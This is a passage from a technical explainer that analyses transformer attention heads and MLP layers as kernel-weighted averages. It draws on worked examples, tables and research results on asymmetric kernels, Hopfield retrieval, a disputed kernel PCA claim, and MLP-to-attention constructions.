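This kernel is symmetric only if $W$ is a symmetric matrix, and ordinary training does not enforce that. Take a text with just two tokens, no causal mask, and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (0, 1)$$

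| Query | Score of a | Score of b | Kernel value of a | Kernel value of b | Weight on a | Weight on b |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| a | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Each token gives most of its weight to the other. No reproducing kernel can do this, because an inner product of feature vectors always satisfies $K(a,b)^2 \le K(a,a)\,K(b,b)$, so $K(a,b)$ cannot exceed both $K(a,a)$ and $K(b,b)$. The head's kernel is also not positive semi-definite, because with coefficients 1 and −1 the sum is 1 − 20.1 − 2.7 + 1 = −20.8, which is negative.

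Symmetry alone would not make the kernel a measure of similarity. The matrix $W = -I$ is symmetric, but among vectors of equal length it gives the most weight to the one least like the query. Using the same matrix for queries and keys does produce a reproducing kernel, but a long key can still receive more weight than the query's own token.

Asymmetry can be useful in language. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) gives the example of "the river flooded the bank" and "the bank flooded the river". A symmetric score is the same in both directions for any pair of words, so on its own it cannot show which one did the flooding. But a model can represent direction in other ways, including position vectors and the causal mask. That may be why the models Tsai and colleagues trained with a shared matrix did almost as well as the others.

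Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured how symmetric $W$ is in trained models. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, $(W + W^\top)/2$, and a skew-symmetric part, $(W - W^\top)/2$. Their score is positive when the symmetric part is larger. It is about zero before training. Encoder-only models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing tokens from the text on both sides, scored higher than decoder-only models such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, which learn to predict the next token. Vision and audio models showed the same difference.

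Saponati and colleagues trace this to the training task. When a model fills in gaps, each token in a pair helps to predict the other, so the pair changes $W$ by roughly the same amount in both directions. In next-token prediction, only the earlier token helps to predict the later one, so decoder-only models have less symmetric kernels. These models also developed a few unusually large columns in $W$, so a few entries of the attended token's vector have an outsized effect on the score. The symmetry score does not test for positive semi-definiteness, so a high score does not establish that a head's kernel measures similarity.

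### Almost any relation can be a kernel

Wright and Gonzalez worked out what kind of kernel attention does have. An ordinary reproducing kernel applies one feature map to both of its arguments and takes an inner product in a Hilbert space. They prove that attention's kernel fits a looser definition with two feature maps:

$$K(u, v) = \langle \Phi_X(u), \Phi_Y(v) \rangle$$

$\Phi_X$ gives the features of the query token and $\Phi_Y$ those of the key token. The features belong to two Banach spaces, in which vectors have lengths but need not have inner products. The angle brackets denote a function that is linear in each argument. The proof expands the exponential as a power series. Each power $(q \cdot k)^n$ is a sum of products of query entries multiplied by the matching products of key entries, so the features are the query products and key products of every order.

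Using two feature maps constrains the kernel very little, because any table of kernel values for a finite set of tokens can be written as inner products of two such maps. We can let $\Phi_X(u)$ be the table's row for $u$, and let $\Phi_Y(v)$ be a vector with a 1 in the position for $v$ and zeros elsewhere. Their inner product is then the table's entry for $u$ and $v$.

Their Theorem 2 concerns what attention can learn. Let $F(u, v)$ be any continuous function of two vectors from closed and bounded regions, and let $\varepsilon$ be any positive tolerance. Then there are numbers $d$ and $m$, and two-layer neural networks $q_1, \ldots, q_d$ and $k_1, \ldots, k_d$ with $m$ hidden units each, such that for all $u$ and $v$

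$$\left| F(u, v) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} q_\ell(u)\, k_\ell(v) \right| < \varepsilon$$

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so with rich enough query and key maps it can approximate any continuous function $F$ of two tokens. If $F$ is the logarithm of a positive kernel, exponentiating the scores approximates that kernel.

A real head is less flexible, because its query and key maps are linear and $d$ is fixed in advance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. If each token has one fixed vector, a head with 64 dimensions has to compute the scores for all these pairs from 50,000 queries and 50,000 keys, which together contain 6.4 million numbers. Earlier layers loosen this limit, since they can compute nonlinear features for the head's linear maps to use.

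Knowing that attention uses a kernel therefore rules out almost nothing about which tokens a head matches. A kernel can be large when $v$ is the subject of the verb $u$, when $v$ comes directly before $u$, or when the two have nothing in common. The claim becomes informative once someone specifies the kernel, for example with a rule that predicts a head's attention weights on new text.

### Different parameters, same predictions

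The parameters alone do not reveal what the kernel measures. Since rotating the query and key matrices together changes nothing, one might ignore them and study only their product $W$. But models also learn their token vectors, and Shalizi points out that this leaves a much larger freedom. If we replace every vector $x$ by $Rx$, for any invertible matrix $R$, and replace $W$ by $R^{-\top} W R^{-1}$, every score stays the same:

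$$(Ru)^\top (R^{-\top} W R^{-1})(Rv) = u^\top W v$$

In the two-token example, the following $R$ leaves $a$ at $(1, 0)$ and moves $b$ to $(1, 0.1)$:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-\top} W R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 30 \\ 10 & -400 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two token vectors go from orthogonal to nearly parallel, with their cosine similarity rising from 0 to 0.995, but the attention scores are still 0, 3, 1 and 0. In this example, the scores can't be inferred from how similar the token vectors are.

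In a complete transformer, the other layers' matrices can compensate for $R$, but normalisation limits the choice of $R$. RMSNorm divides each vector by a multiple of its length, and apart from a uniform rescaling, only rotations and reflections preserve the relative lengths of all vectors. These also preserve angles, so cosines between vectors in the residual stream are better defined than Shalizi's argument suggests. This doesn't apply to the angle between a query and a key, at least in a head like GPT-2's, because we can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing any scores.

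Even the attention weights do not determine the kernel completely. The softmax divides by a separate sum for each query, so multiplying $K$ by any positive function of the query does not change the weights. Multiplying $a$'s row of the table by 0.135 changes its values to 0.135 and 2.7, which makes the kernel symmetric. It is still not a reproducing kernel, because each token has a larger value with the other than with itself. With three tokens, rescaling may not make the kernel symmetric. For example, no symmetric kernel can give $b$ more weight than $c$ when $a$ is the query, $c$ more than $a$ when $b$ is the query, and $a$ more than $b$ when $c$ is the query.

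### What carries over from kernel regression

Any softmax head has the properties of kernel averages that follow from the formula alone. For example, its output always stays within the range of the stored values, and for fixed attention weights it is a linear function of those values.

The theorems about accuracy mostly do not carry over to attention. A typical one shows that the kernel average converges to $f(x)$, where $f$ is an unknown function, if the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are independent draws, each $y_i$ equals $f(x_i)$ plus noise, and the statistician narrows the bandwidth at a suitable rate as data accumulate. The tokens in a text depend on one another, and no outcome is measured separately, because each token's vector supplies both its key and its value. Nor does anything make the bandwidth shrink at the required rate as the text grows longer.

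The goal is different as well, because a head averages in order to bring in information from other positions. If we regard the head as estimating the function $W_V$ at the current token, its error is

$$r_t - W_V n_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, W_V (n_s - n_t)$$

A statistician would call this bias and try to reduce it, but here it is the information that the head adds.

### Weights that follow position

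Position is the clearest case of a kernel that measures something other than resemblance. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) separates the two influences by splitting each token's vector into a position part $p$ and a content part $c$. Leaving out the overall mean, the score then has four terms:

$$u^\top W v = p_u^\top W p_v + p_u^\top W c_v + c_u^\top W p_v + c_u^\top W c_v$$

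In heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, the position–position term mostly determines the pattern.

We can apply the same idea to the kernel itself. If a key is the sum of a position part and a content part, the exponential turns the sum into a product:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot (p_s + c_s)}{\sqrt d}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot p_s}{\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot c_s}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

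Dividing the first factor by its sum over all positions gives the head's positional kernel, the attention pattern the head would have if every position held the same content. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the positional kernels of some first-layer heads concentrate on the last few tokens, while others decline slowly with distance and a few are almost flat. The split is less exact in later layers, where the vectors also encode information such as whether the current sentence is the first, second or third in the text.

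A previous-token head has a narrow positional kernel. Suppose position adds 8 to the score of the previous token, and content raises or lowers any score by at most 1. In a text of 100 tokens, the previous token then gets at least 80% of the weight, whatever the words are. The head still computes a kernel-weighted average, but its kernel measures whether a token is one step back. The head is useful because it copies information about each token to the next position, where induction heads in later layers can use it to continue repeated sequences.

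Many models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on where its token stands. With these rotary embeddings, the score depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. Bunks, Dixon and Di Giorgi (2025), in *Composing Kernel Models with Self-Attention*, replaced the rotations with a positional kernel that multiplies the usual exponential:

$$G(t, s) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \sigma_k^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{|t-s|}{l_k}\right)\exp\!\left(-2\alpha_k^2 \sin^2\frac{|t-s|}{\tau_k}\right)$$

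Each of the eight terms oscillates and decays with distance, and has four learned constants. On 13 million characters of Charles Dickens, a four-block model reached a lower validation loss with this kernel than with rotary embeddings. A version with only the decay also beat rotary embeddings, though by less. The experiment was small, and the model predicted single characters instead of word pieces, so the advantage may not hold for larger models. The explicit kernel makes a head easier to interpret, because anyone can plot its positional factor against distance without running the model.

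Content seems to matter more than position overall, at least in image models. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses 5,000 photographs to analyse two models, a standard vision transformer trained with labels and DINOv2, which was trained without them. The position part of a patch's vector is the average vector at that place in the image minus the overall mean, and the content part is whatever remains. As a check, simple classifiers tried to recover a patch's location from its content part and did no better than guessing.

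The analysis then applies a singular value decomposition to $W$, which breaks the score into pairs of directions. Each pair contributes to the score when the query token's vector lies along one direction and the key token's vector lies along the other. Content–content matches made up the largest share of the scores' total size, followed by content–position matches. Individual heads specialised in content–content, content–position or position–position matching. Even a content–content match does not always indicate similarity, because the two directions can represent different things, such as an object and one of its parts.

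### Attention as memory retrieval

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, describe attention as looking something up in a memory. A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, stores a set of patterns. Given a damaged version of one, it changes its state step by step until it reaches a stable state, ideally the original pattern. Their version, which builds on a model by Krotov and Hopfield, stores continuous vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ as the columns of a matrix $X$ and updates its state $\xi$ by the rule

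$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\, \text{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

Each update lowers the following energy function or leaves it unchanged, so repeated updates bring the energy to that of a stationary point:

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_i \exp(\beta\, x_i \cdot \xi) + \frac12 \|\xi\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

If the keys are the stored patterns, the query is the state, and $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$, then updating the state once and multiplying the result by a value matrix gives the attention formula.

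Ramsauer and colleagues identify three kinds of stable state: an average over all patterns, an average over a cluster of similar patterns, and a single retrieved pattern. To see how the weights in one update change with $\beta$, let the patterns be $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0.96, 0.28)$ and $C = (0, -1)$, and let the query equal $A$.

| β | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Result |
|--|--|--|--|--|
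| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.312 | average over everything |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.000 | average over a cluster |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | one pattern |

The arrangement of the patterns matters too. With $\beta = 10$, a query equal to $C$ retrieves $C$ with a weight above 0.999, because no other pattern is close to it. Ramsauer and colleagues measure this isolation by the separation of a pattern:

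$$\Delta_i = x_i \cdot x_i - \max_{j \ne i} x_i \cdot x_j$$

The separation $\Delta_i$ is 0.04 for $A$ and 1 for $C$. "Hopfield Networks is All You Need" proves that a single update retrieves a well-separated pattern from a nearby query, with an error that shrinks exponentially as $\beta\Delta_i$ grows. This matters because an attention layer performs only one update. The paper also reports that in trained transformers, heads in the first layers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers mostly average over subsets.

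These categories describe how many tokens share the attention weight, but not why those tokens receive it. A previous-token head would count as retrieving a single pattern, even though it selects that pattern by position alone. The memory also holds only the current text, so this kind of retrieval does not explain how a model recalls facts from its training.

The equivalence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) limits the exact match to a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, explains that when values differ from keys, the output is still a softmax lookup but no longer necessarily lowers this energy function. A transformer also applies a fixed number of different layers rather than repeating one update until the state settles. The original memory returns a cleaned-up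 version of the query, but the output of a head with its own value matrix need not resemble the query, just as a number in a phone book need not resemble the name.

### The kernel PCA dispute

Teo and Nguyen (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, claim that a trained head performs kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) on its keys and outputs the query's coordinates along the resulting directions. Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and describes each point by its coordinates along them. Kernel PCA does the same after a feature map turns the points into longer vectors.

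Their derivation starts after the head has computed its queries and keys. On those vectors, $\exp(x \cdot y/\sqrt d)$ is an ordinary reproducing kernel with some feature map $\phi$. They divide $\phi(x)$ by the softmax denominator, $g(x) = \sum_j \exp(x \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)$. Each principal axis is then a weighted sum of the keys' centred feature vectors. If axis $m$ has coefficients $a_{mj}$ with mean $\bar a_m$, the query's coordinate along it is

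$$h_m(q) = \sum_j \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{g(q)}\, v_{jm}, \qquad v_{jm} = \frac{a_{mj} - \bar a_m}{g(k_j)}$$

The fraction is the softmax weight, so attention has the same form as kernel PCA if the values equal $v_{jm}$. That condition is hard to meet, because the coefficients come from an eigenvalue problem that involves every key in the text, whereas a real head computes each value from one token's vector with a fixed matrix.

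Teo and Nguyen argue that training produces these values anyway, and offer two pieces of evidence from ViT-tiny, a small image model. First, the projection loss, which is the squared distance between a query's feature vector and its reconstruction from the head's output, fell during training. Second, they calculated the coefficients that the learned values imply and checked whether these were eigenvectors of the keys' kernel matrix, as the theory requires. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix scales all its entries by the same factor, the eigenvalue. The differences between the factors they found were close to zero, while the eigenvalues averaged 40.07 and reached 648.46.

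Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, could not confirm this. They calculated the predicted values directly from the keys and compared them with the learned values in ten vision transformers, using every head and 100 images. They later did the same for nine encoder-only language models. In the table, 1 would be a perfect match, and the ranges are across models.

| Measure of agreement | Vision models | Language models |
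|--|--|--|
| Cosine, columns in their given order | 0.09–0.15 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Cosine, columns in the best order | 0.29–0.32 | 0.21–0.57 |
| Linear CKA | 0.05–0.11 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Kernel CKA | 0.25–0.32 | 0.28–0.45 |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among tokens in two sets of vectors. It is probably the fairest of these measures because it doesn't depend on the signs of the eigenvectors, which are arbitrary, or on which column belongs to which axis, which the theory does not specify. A wrong sign could hide a match when columns are compared by cosine. The entry-by-entry comparisons have the same problem, so it means little that all 114,000 failed. Sarıtaş and Yıldız themselves consider that test possibly too strict. The cosines of about 0.3 are not impressive. If they refer to the best pair of columns in each head, as their label suggests, random vectors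 of the same size would reach about 0.25.

The projection loss did fall when Sarıtaş and Yıldız retrained the model, but they found that it fell mainly because the head's outputs shrank. The original graph had plotted the logarithm of the loss without being labeled that way, and the code had left out a scaling factor. With both corrected, the squared length of the queries' feature vectors was about 0.001, roughly a thousand times smaller than that of the head's outputs. A projection cannot be longer than the vector it comes from, so these outputs cannot be the projections that the theory describes unless they are first rescaled.

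The eigenvalues did not match either. They averaged between 0.00003 and 0.00007 across the ten vision models, compared with the reported 40.07. The definition of the kernel matrix also rules out the published figures. Its diagonal entries, $\exp(\|k_j\|^2/\sqrt d)/g(k_j)^2$, cannot exceed 1, because the exponential in the numerator is at least 1 and is also one of the terms in $g(k_j)$. The eigenvalues therefore add up to at most the number of tokens, which is 197 in a standard ViT-tiny, so none of them can be 648. With eigenvalues as small as those measured, the differences that Teo and Nguyen plotted will be close to zero for almost any vectors. Sarıtaş and Yıldız got a similar-looking graph after adding random noise to true eigenvectors.

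The reproduction also has limits. For some models, the eigenvalue calculation was unstable until Sarıtaş and Yıldız standardised the keys. Standardising changed the largest eigenvalue by up to a factor of five, but it stayed near 0.001 or below. Sarıtaş and Yıldız also did not test decoder-only language models, which generate text. Even so, the low CKA scores across 19 models are strong evidence against the claim that training leads to kernel PCA. Teo and Nguyen do not appear to have published a reply.

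Teo and Nguyen derived a noise-resistant attention method from their theory. Sarıtaş and Yıldız do not dispute that the method works, or that attention might be some other kind of projection. They compare the theory with a 2023 proposal by Chen and colleagues, who relate attention to a singular value decomposition that allows asymmetric kernels. Chen and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes a head towards the kernel's principal directions. Without that term, a head's values are not guaranteed to line up with those directions.

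## Can an MLP layer be written as a kernel-weighted average?

An ordinary MLP layer is not a kernel-weighted average, because it never divides by the sum of its weights. Its formula is closer to a kernel machine's. However, researchers have found exact ways to rewrite MLP neurons as attention heads and attention heads as MLPs. Some have also trained models that replace the MLP layers with averages over learned vectors.

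### The sum over neurons

Recall that an MLP layer without gates computes a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(n) = \sum_j \phi(w_j \cdot n + b_j)\, o_j + c$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares this sum, without its biases, to an older design called a neural memory. A neural memory also has learned keys $w_j$ and values $o_j$, but it computes the weights with a softmax, so its output is a weighted average. The paper therefore describes MLP layers as "unnormalized" memories. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the comparison to the inventors of the transformer, in 2017.

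| | Kernel-weighted average | MLP layer |
|--|--|--|
| Stored inputs | Data points, or the current text's tokens in an attention head | Learned keys, the same for every text |
| Weight before division | Never negative | Can be negative with GELU or SiLU |
| Division by the sum of weights | Yes | No |
| Biases | None | One per neuron, plus a constant vector |

The keys in an MLP layer are learned, but the points in a kernel average can come from anywhere, so this isn't an obstacle. It matters much more that the layer doesn't divide its weights by their sum. Suppose three neurons have scores of 2, 1 and −1, biases included, and values of 10, 20 and 30. The GELU gives them weights of 1.95, 0.84 and −0.16, and the layer returns 31.6, more than any of the three values. A softmax would give weights of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 and an average of 13.3. Adding a second copy of every neuron would double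 the layer's output but leave the softmax average unchanged.

If $\phi$ is the ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, we can separate the two effects. Let $S(n)$ be the sum of the weights. Whenever $S(n)$ is above zero,

$$\text{MLP}(n) = c + S(n) \sum_j \frac{\phi(w_j \cdot n + b_j)}{S(n)}\, o_j$$

The sum on the right is a kernel-weighted average with the smoothing kernel $\phi(w_j \cdot n + b_j)$, so a ReLU layer is this average multiplied by the total response of its neurons, $S(n)$, plus a constant. Dividing by $S(n)$ would discard that total, which determines how much the layer changes the residual stream.

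We can remove the negative weights without changing the layer's output. The GELU never falls below about −0.17, so we can add 0.17 to every neuron's weight and subtract $0.17 \sum_j o_j$ from the constant $c$. But a neuron with a score of zero then has a weight of 0.17, so the average includes many neurons that barely respond to the input.

We can absorb the biases $b_j$ into the keys by appending a 1 to $n$ and $b_j$ to the $j$th key, which makes the score a plain dot product again. In a softmax, a bias would multiply a key's unnormalised weight by $e^{b_j}$ for every input, whereas in an MLP layer it shifts the threshold at which the neuron starts to respond.

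With $\phi(w_j \cdot n + b_j)$ as the kernel, $o_j$ as the coefficients and $c$ as the constant, the layer has the form of a kernel machine, but the kernel is usually not a reproducing kernel. For example, $\text{ReLU}(u \cdot v)$ is symmetric but not positive semi-definite. For unit vectors $u_i$ at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° with coefficients $a_i$ of 2, −3, 3 and −2, the sum $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j \text{ReLU}(u_i \cdot u_j)$ is about −3.7, and a positive semi-definite kernel can't give a negative sum. Training also chooses both the keys and the coefficients, while a standard kernel machine uses its training examples as the stored points. The representer theorem therefore doesn't explain why an MLP layer has this form.

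### One neuron as an attention head

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that a single neuron can be an attention head. Their theorem applies to the SiLU, a function similar to the GELU that multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. Write $z = w_j \cdot n$ for the neuron's score, with any bias already inside the key. A softmax over the two scores $z$ and 0 gives the first a weight of

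$$\frac{e^z}{e^z + e^0} = \text{sigmoid}(z)$$

If the values are also $z$ and 0, their weighted average is

$$\text{sigmoid}(z) \cdot z + \text{sigmoid}(-z) \cdot 0 = \text{SiLU}(z)$$

For $z = 2$, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the average is 1.76. For $z = -2$, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the average is −0.24.

To build this into a transformer, Huben and Morris add an extra token to the text and let every other token attend only to itself and to the extra one. The neuron's key $w_j$ is used for both the query and the value of a head with a single internal dimension, and the output matrix multiplies the result by $o_j$. Because the heads of a layer add their outputs, one head per neuron reproduces the whole MLP layer. The match is approximate for GELU neurons, since $\text{SiLU}(1.702z)/1.702$ differs from the GELU by at most 0.0203.

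Each of these heads computes a kernel-weighted average of just two numbers, the response of the current token and zero. The value is the input's projection onto the direction $w_j$, not a stored pattern. The stored vector $o_j$ only multiplies the result afterwards, and the heads do not average across neurons. They resemble the attention heads with a learned sink in gpt-oss, which also shrink their output towards zero when nothing matches the query.

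The construction needs a great many attention heads. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96, and Huben and Morris calculate that replacing its MLP would take another 49,152. GPT-3's MLP layers have only about twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but replacing them would take about 500 times as many heads. The unusual mask is another difficulty. It can be built into the weights, but a worst-case estimate for GPT-2 requires adding more than a billion to some attention scores.

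Huben and Morris hoped that researchers could then study MLP layers with the methods that had worked on attention heads. Those methods often start by looking at which tokens a head attends to. In a converted head, each token can attend only to itself or to the extra token, so the attention pattern shows only $\text{sigmoid}(z)$. Researchers can already compute that value from the neuron, so the conversion probably doesn't make the neuron easier to understand.

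### Training models that average over learned vectors

Another approach is to train a model whose fixed memory really is part of an average. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, removed the MLP layers and gave each attention head $N$ learned pairs of keys $m_i$ and values $u_i$, which they call persistent vectors. Leaving out the position terms, the head computes

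$$r_t = \frac{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt d)\, v_s + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(q_t \cdot m_i/\sqrt d)\, u_i}{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt d) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(q_t \cdot m_i/\sqrt d)}$$

The tokens of the text and the persistent vectors share a fixed total weight. If no token matches the query, most of the weight can go to the persistent vectors, which are the same for every text.

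These models did about as well as ordinary transformers. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, a model with 39 million parameters scored 1.01 bits per character, compared with 1.02 for a transformer of the same size. A larger model with 114 million parameters scored 0.98, the same as a transformer with 209 million. On text8, another character-level test, the larger model scored 1.08, slightly worse than the transformer's 1.07.

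A version without the persistent vectors performed poorly. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried keeping separate MLP layers and replacing only the ReLU with a softmax. This version did worse than the one in which tokens and persistent vectors share a softmax, although it also had fewer layers.

*TokenFormer* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It replaces the MLP layers, and the matrices that compute queries, keys, values and outputs, with attention over learned key–value pairs, so a trained model can be enlarged by adding more pairs. The largest model, grown in steps from 124 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 11.77. An ordinary transformer of the same size reached 11.63 but took about three times as much compute to train.

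However, TokenFormer's attention over parameters is not an average, because its weights can be negative and needn't add up to one. TokenFormer computes them by dividing the scores by the square root of the sum of their squares, then applying the GELU. Wang, Fan and colleagues compared this with softmax on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark.

| Function applied to scores | Normalisation | Accuracy |
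|--|--|--|
| Exponential (softmax) | Sum of absolute values | 79.6% |
| GELU | Sum of absolute values | 81.7% |
| GELU | Square root of sum of squares | 82.5% |

They attribute the softmax's lower accuracy to its small gradients, which make training unstable. The version that worked best has weights more like those of an MLP layer.

A model can also omit fixed keys and values. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) removed the MLP layers without adding anything like persistent vectors in their place. Attention and normalisation are the only nonlinear steps left in such a model. They compared a 20-layer attention-only model of 24 million parameters with three ordinary transformers, training each on 105 billion tokens.

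| Ordinary transformer matched for | Its parameters | Its advantage in loss (nats) |
|--|--|--|
| Number of layers | 87 million | 0.470 |
| Training computation | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Number of parameters | 24 million | about 0.006 |

Deleting the MLP layers without changing anything else raises the loss by 0.47 nats, which corresponds to a 60% higher perplexity. But when both models have the same number of parameters, 20 attention layers do almost as well as 4 ordinary blocks. This may explain why the model Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained without persistent vectors did so badly, since it had lost parameters as well as MLP layers. The figure of 0.006 comes from two pairs of training runs. In a third pair, the ordinary transformer became unstable and had the higher final loss.

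The remaining disadvantage was largest where the preceding text was of little use for prediction. On educational web text, where prediction depends more on knowledge from training, the gap between models of equal size was 0.040 nats. Ndubuaku and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats before running the experiment. None of their models had more than 87 million parameters, and they expect the gap on knowledge-heavy text to be wider in larger models.

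All these researchers trained new models. Their results show that averages can do much of what an MLP layer does, but they don't show what the MLP layers of ordinary models compute.

### Two keys per neuron

SwiGLU is the gated layer introduced earlier, with SiLU as its nonlinear function, so it weights each neuron's value $o_j$ by $\text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot n)\,(w_j \cdot n)$.

In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick describes the gate as determining whether a neuron is relevant, which leaves the other input vector to set how much of the output to add or subtract. This is roughly right, but a SwiGLU gate also scales the neuron's weight. As $g_j \cdot n$ rises from 2 to 4, the factor the gate contributes rises from 1.76 to 3.93. The weight is the product of the two responses, so both affect its size and sign.

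| Response to $g_j$ | Response to $w_j$ | Weight on $o_j$ |
|--|--|--|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

This takes the layer further from an average. With the GELU, adding 0.17 made every weight non-negative. With SwiGLU, the lowest possible weight depends on the lengths of $g_j$, $w_j$ and $n$, so the added constant might have to be so large that all the neurons would have nearly equal weights.

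The sign of a gated neuron's value is also arbitrary, because replacing $w_j$ with $-w_j$ and $o_j$ with $-o_j$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged for every input. Whether $o_j$ or $-o_j$ is the stored output therefore depends on the sign chosen for $w_j$. If $g_j = w_j$, the neuron does behave like a smoothing kernel, because its weight is $(w_j \cdot n)^2$ times a sigmoid, which is never negative. However, nothing in ordinary training makes $g_j$ and $w_j$ equal.

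Huben and Morris's theorem does not cover SwiGLU neurons. A head that uses $g_j$ for its query and $w_j$ for its value returns $\text{sigmoid}(g_j \cdot n)(w_j \cdot n)$, which is a neuron from an older gated layer, the GLU. SwiGLU also multiplies this by $g_j \cdot n$. The construction cannot do this because a head's values are linear in the token vectors.

### Averages over experts

Gating also appears on a larger scale. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small MLPs, the experts, and a router that assigns each expert a weight for every token. Usually only the few experts with the largest weights run. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts with Nadaraya-Watson Kernel*, point out that a softmax router has the form of a kernel average:

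$$\text{MoE}(n) = \sum_m \frac{\exp(r_m \cdot n)}{\sum_l \exp(r_l \cdot n)}\, E_m(n)$$

$r_m$ is a learned vector for expert $m$, and $E_m(n)$ is that expert's output. The weights are positive and sum to one, so this layer fits the Nadaraya–Watson formula better than an ordinary MLP layer does. If the layer drops all but a few experts, it must rescale the remaining weights for them to sum to one. But each expert computes a new output for every input, so the layer does not average stored outputs. For example, if two experts return $n$ and $2n$, the layer's output grows without limit as $n$ grows, which an average of stored values cannot do.

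We can also write the mixture as one large MLP. In *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*, Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call a neuron's key and value a "memory cell" and its weight a "memory coefficient". In these terms, the router acts as a shared gate that multiplies the coefficients of all the cells in an expert by the same number.

Zheng and colleagues go further and call ordinary MLP layers a special case of Nadaraya–Watson regression. They write the MLP formula with a normalisation of the neurons' scores, then allow normalisations other than division by the sum. The MLP layers in most transformers normalise the input vector but do not normalise across neurons. If the weights no longer have to sum to one, almost any weighted sum qualifies as Nadaraya–Watson regression, and the term no longer implies that the output is an average.

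The comparison did lead them to a new router, KERN. It divides the scores by their L2 norm, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a learned scale. They trained language models with several routers on 50 billion tokens of web text and tested them on six question-answering and common-sense benchmarks. The models in each column use the same number of parameters per token, and the dense model has a single MLP in place of the experts.

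| Average accuracy | 125M active | 350M active | 1.3B active |
|--|--|--|--|
| Dense | 48.51% | 51.05% | 56.11% |
| Softmax router | 49.88% | 52.46% | 56.49% |
| Tanh router | 51.53% | 54.18% | 58.04% |
| Sigmoid router | 51.80% | 54.72% | 58.55% |
| KERN | 52.14% | 55.13% | 58.88% |

KERN had the highest average at every size, but it led the sigmoid router by at most 0.41 points, which could be noise. The gap between the softmax router and the other three is more convincing. The softmax router, the only one whose weights form a true average, scored 1.5 to 2.7 points lower than the others.

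### Attention as an MLP

The translation also works in the other direction. Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, describe an attention head as a two-layer MLP that the model builds anew from each text. Every visible token $s$ supplies one hidden unit. In the notation used so far, the unit's key is $W_Q^\top k_s/\sqrt d$ and its value is $W_O v_s$, so the head's contribution to the residual stream is

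$$W_O r_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, W_O v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{W_Q^\top k_s}{\sqrt d} \cdot n_t\right)$$

This is the attention formula with its matrices grouped differently. Each head has one hidden unit per token, so the number of hidden units grows with the text. McCormick lists Llama 3 8B as having 32 heads and 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, so its attention layers have more hidden units than its MLP layers once a text is longer than 448 tokens.

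Two differences from an ordinary MLP remain. An MLP computes each neuron's activation separately, while the softmax makes each token's activation depend on the scores of all the others. The keys and values of one head are also confined to a small part of the residual stream's space (128 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B).

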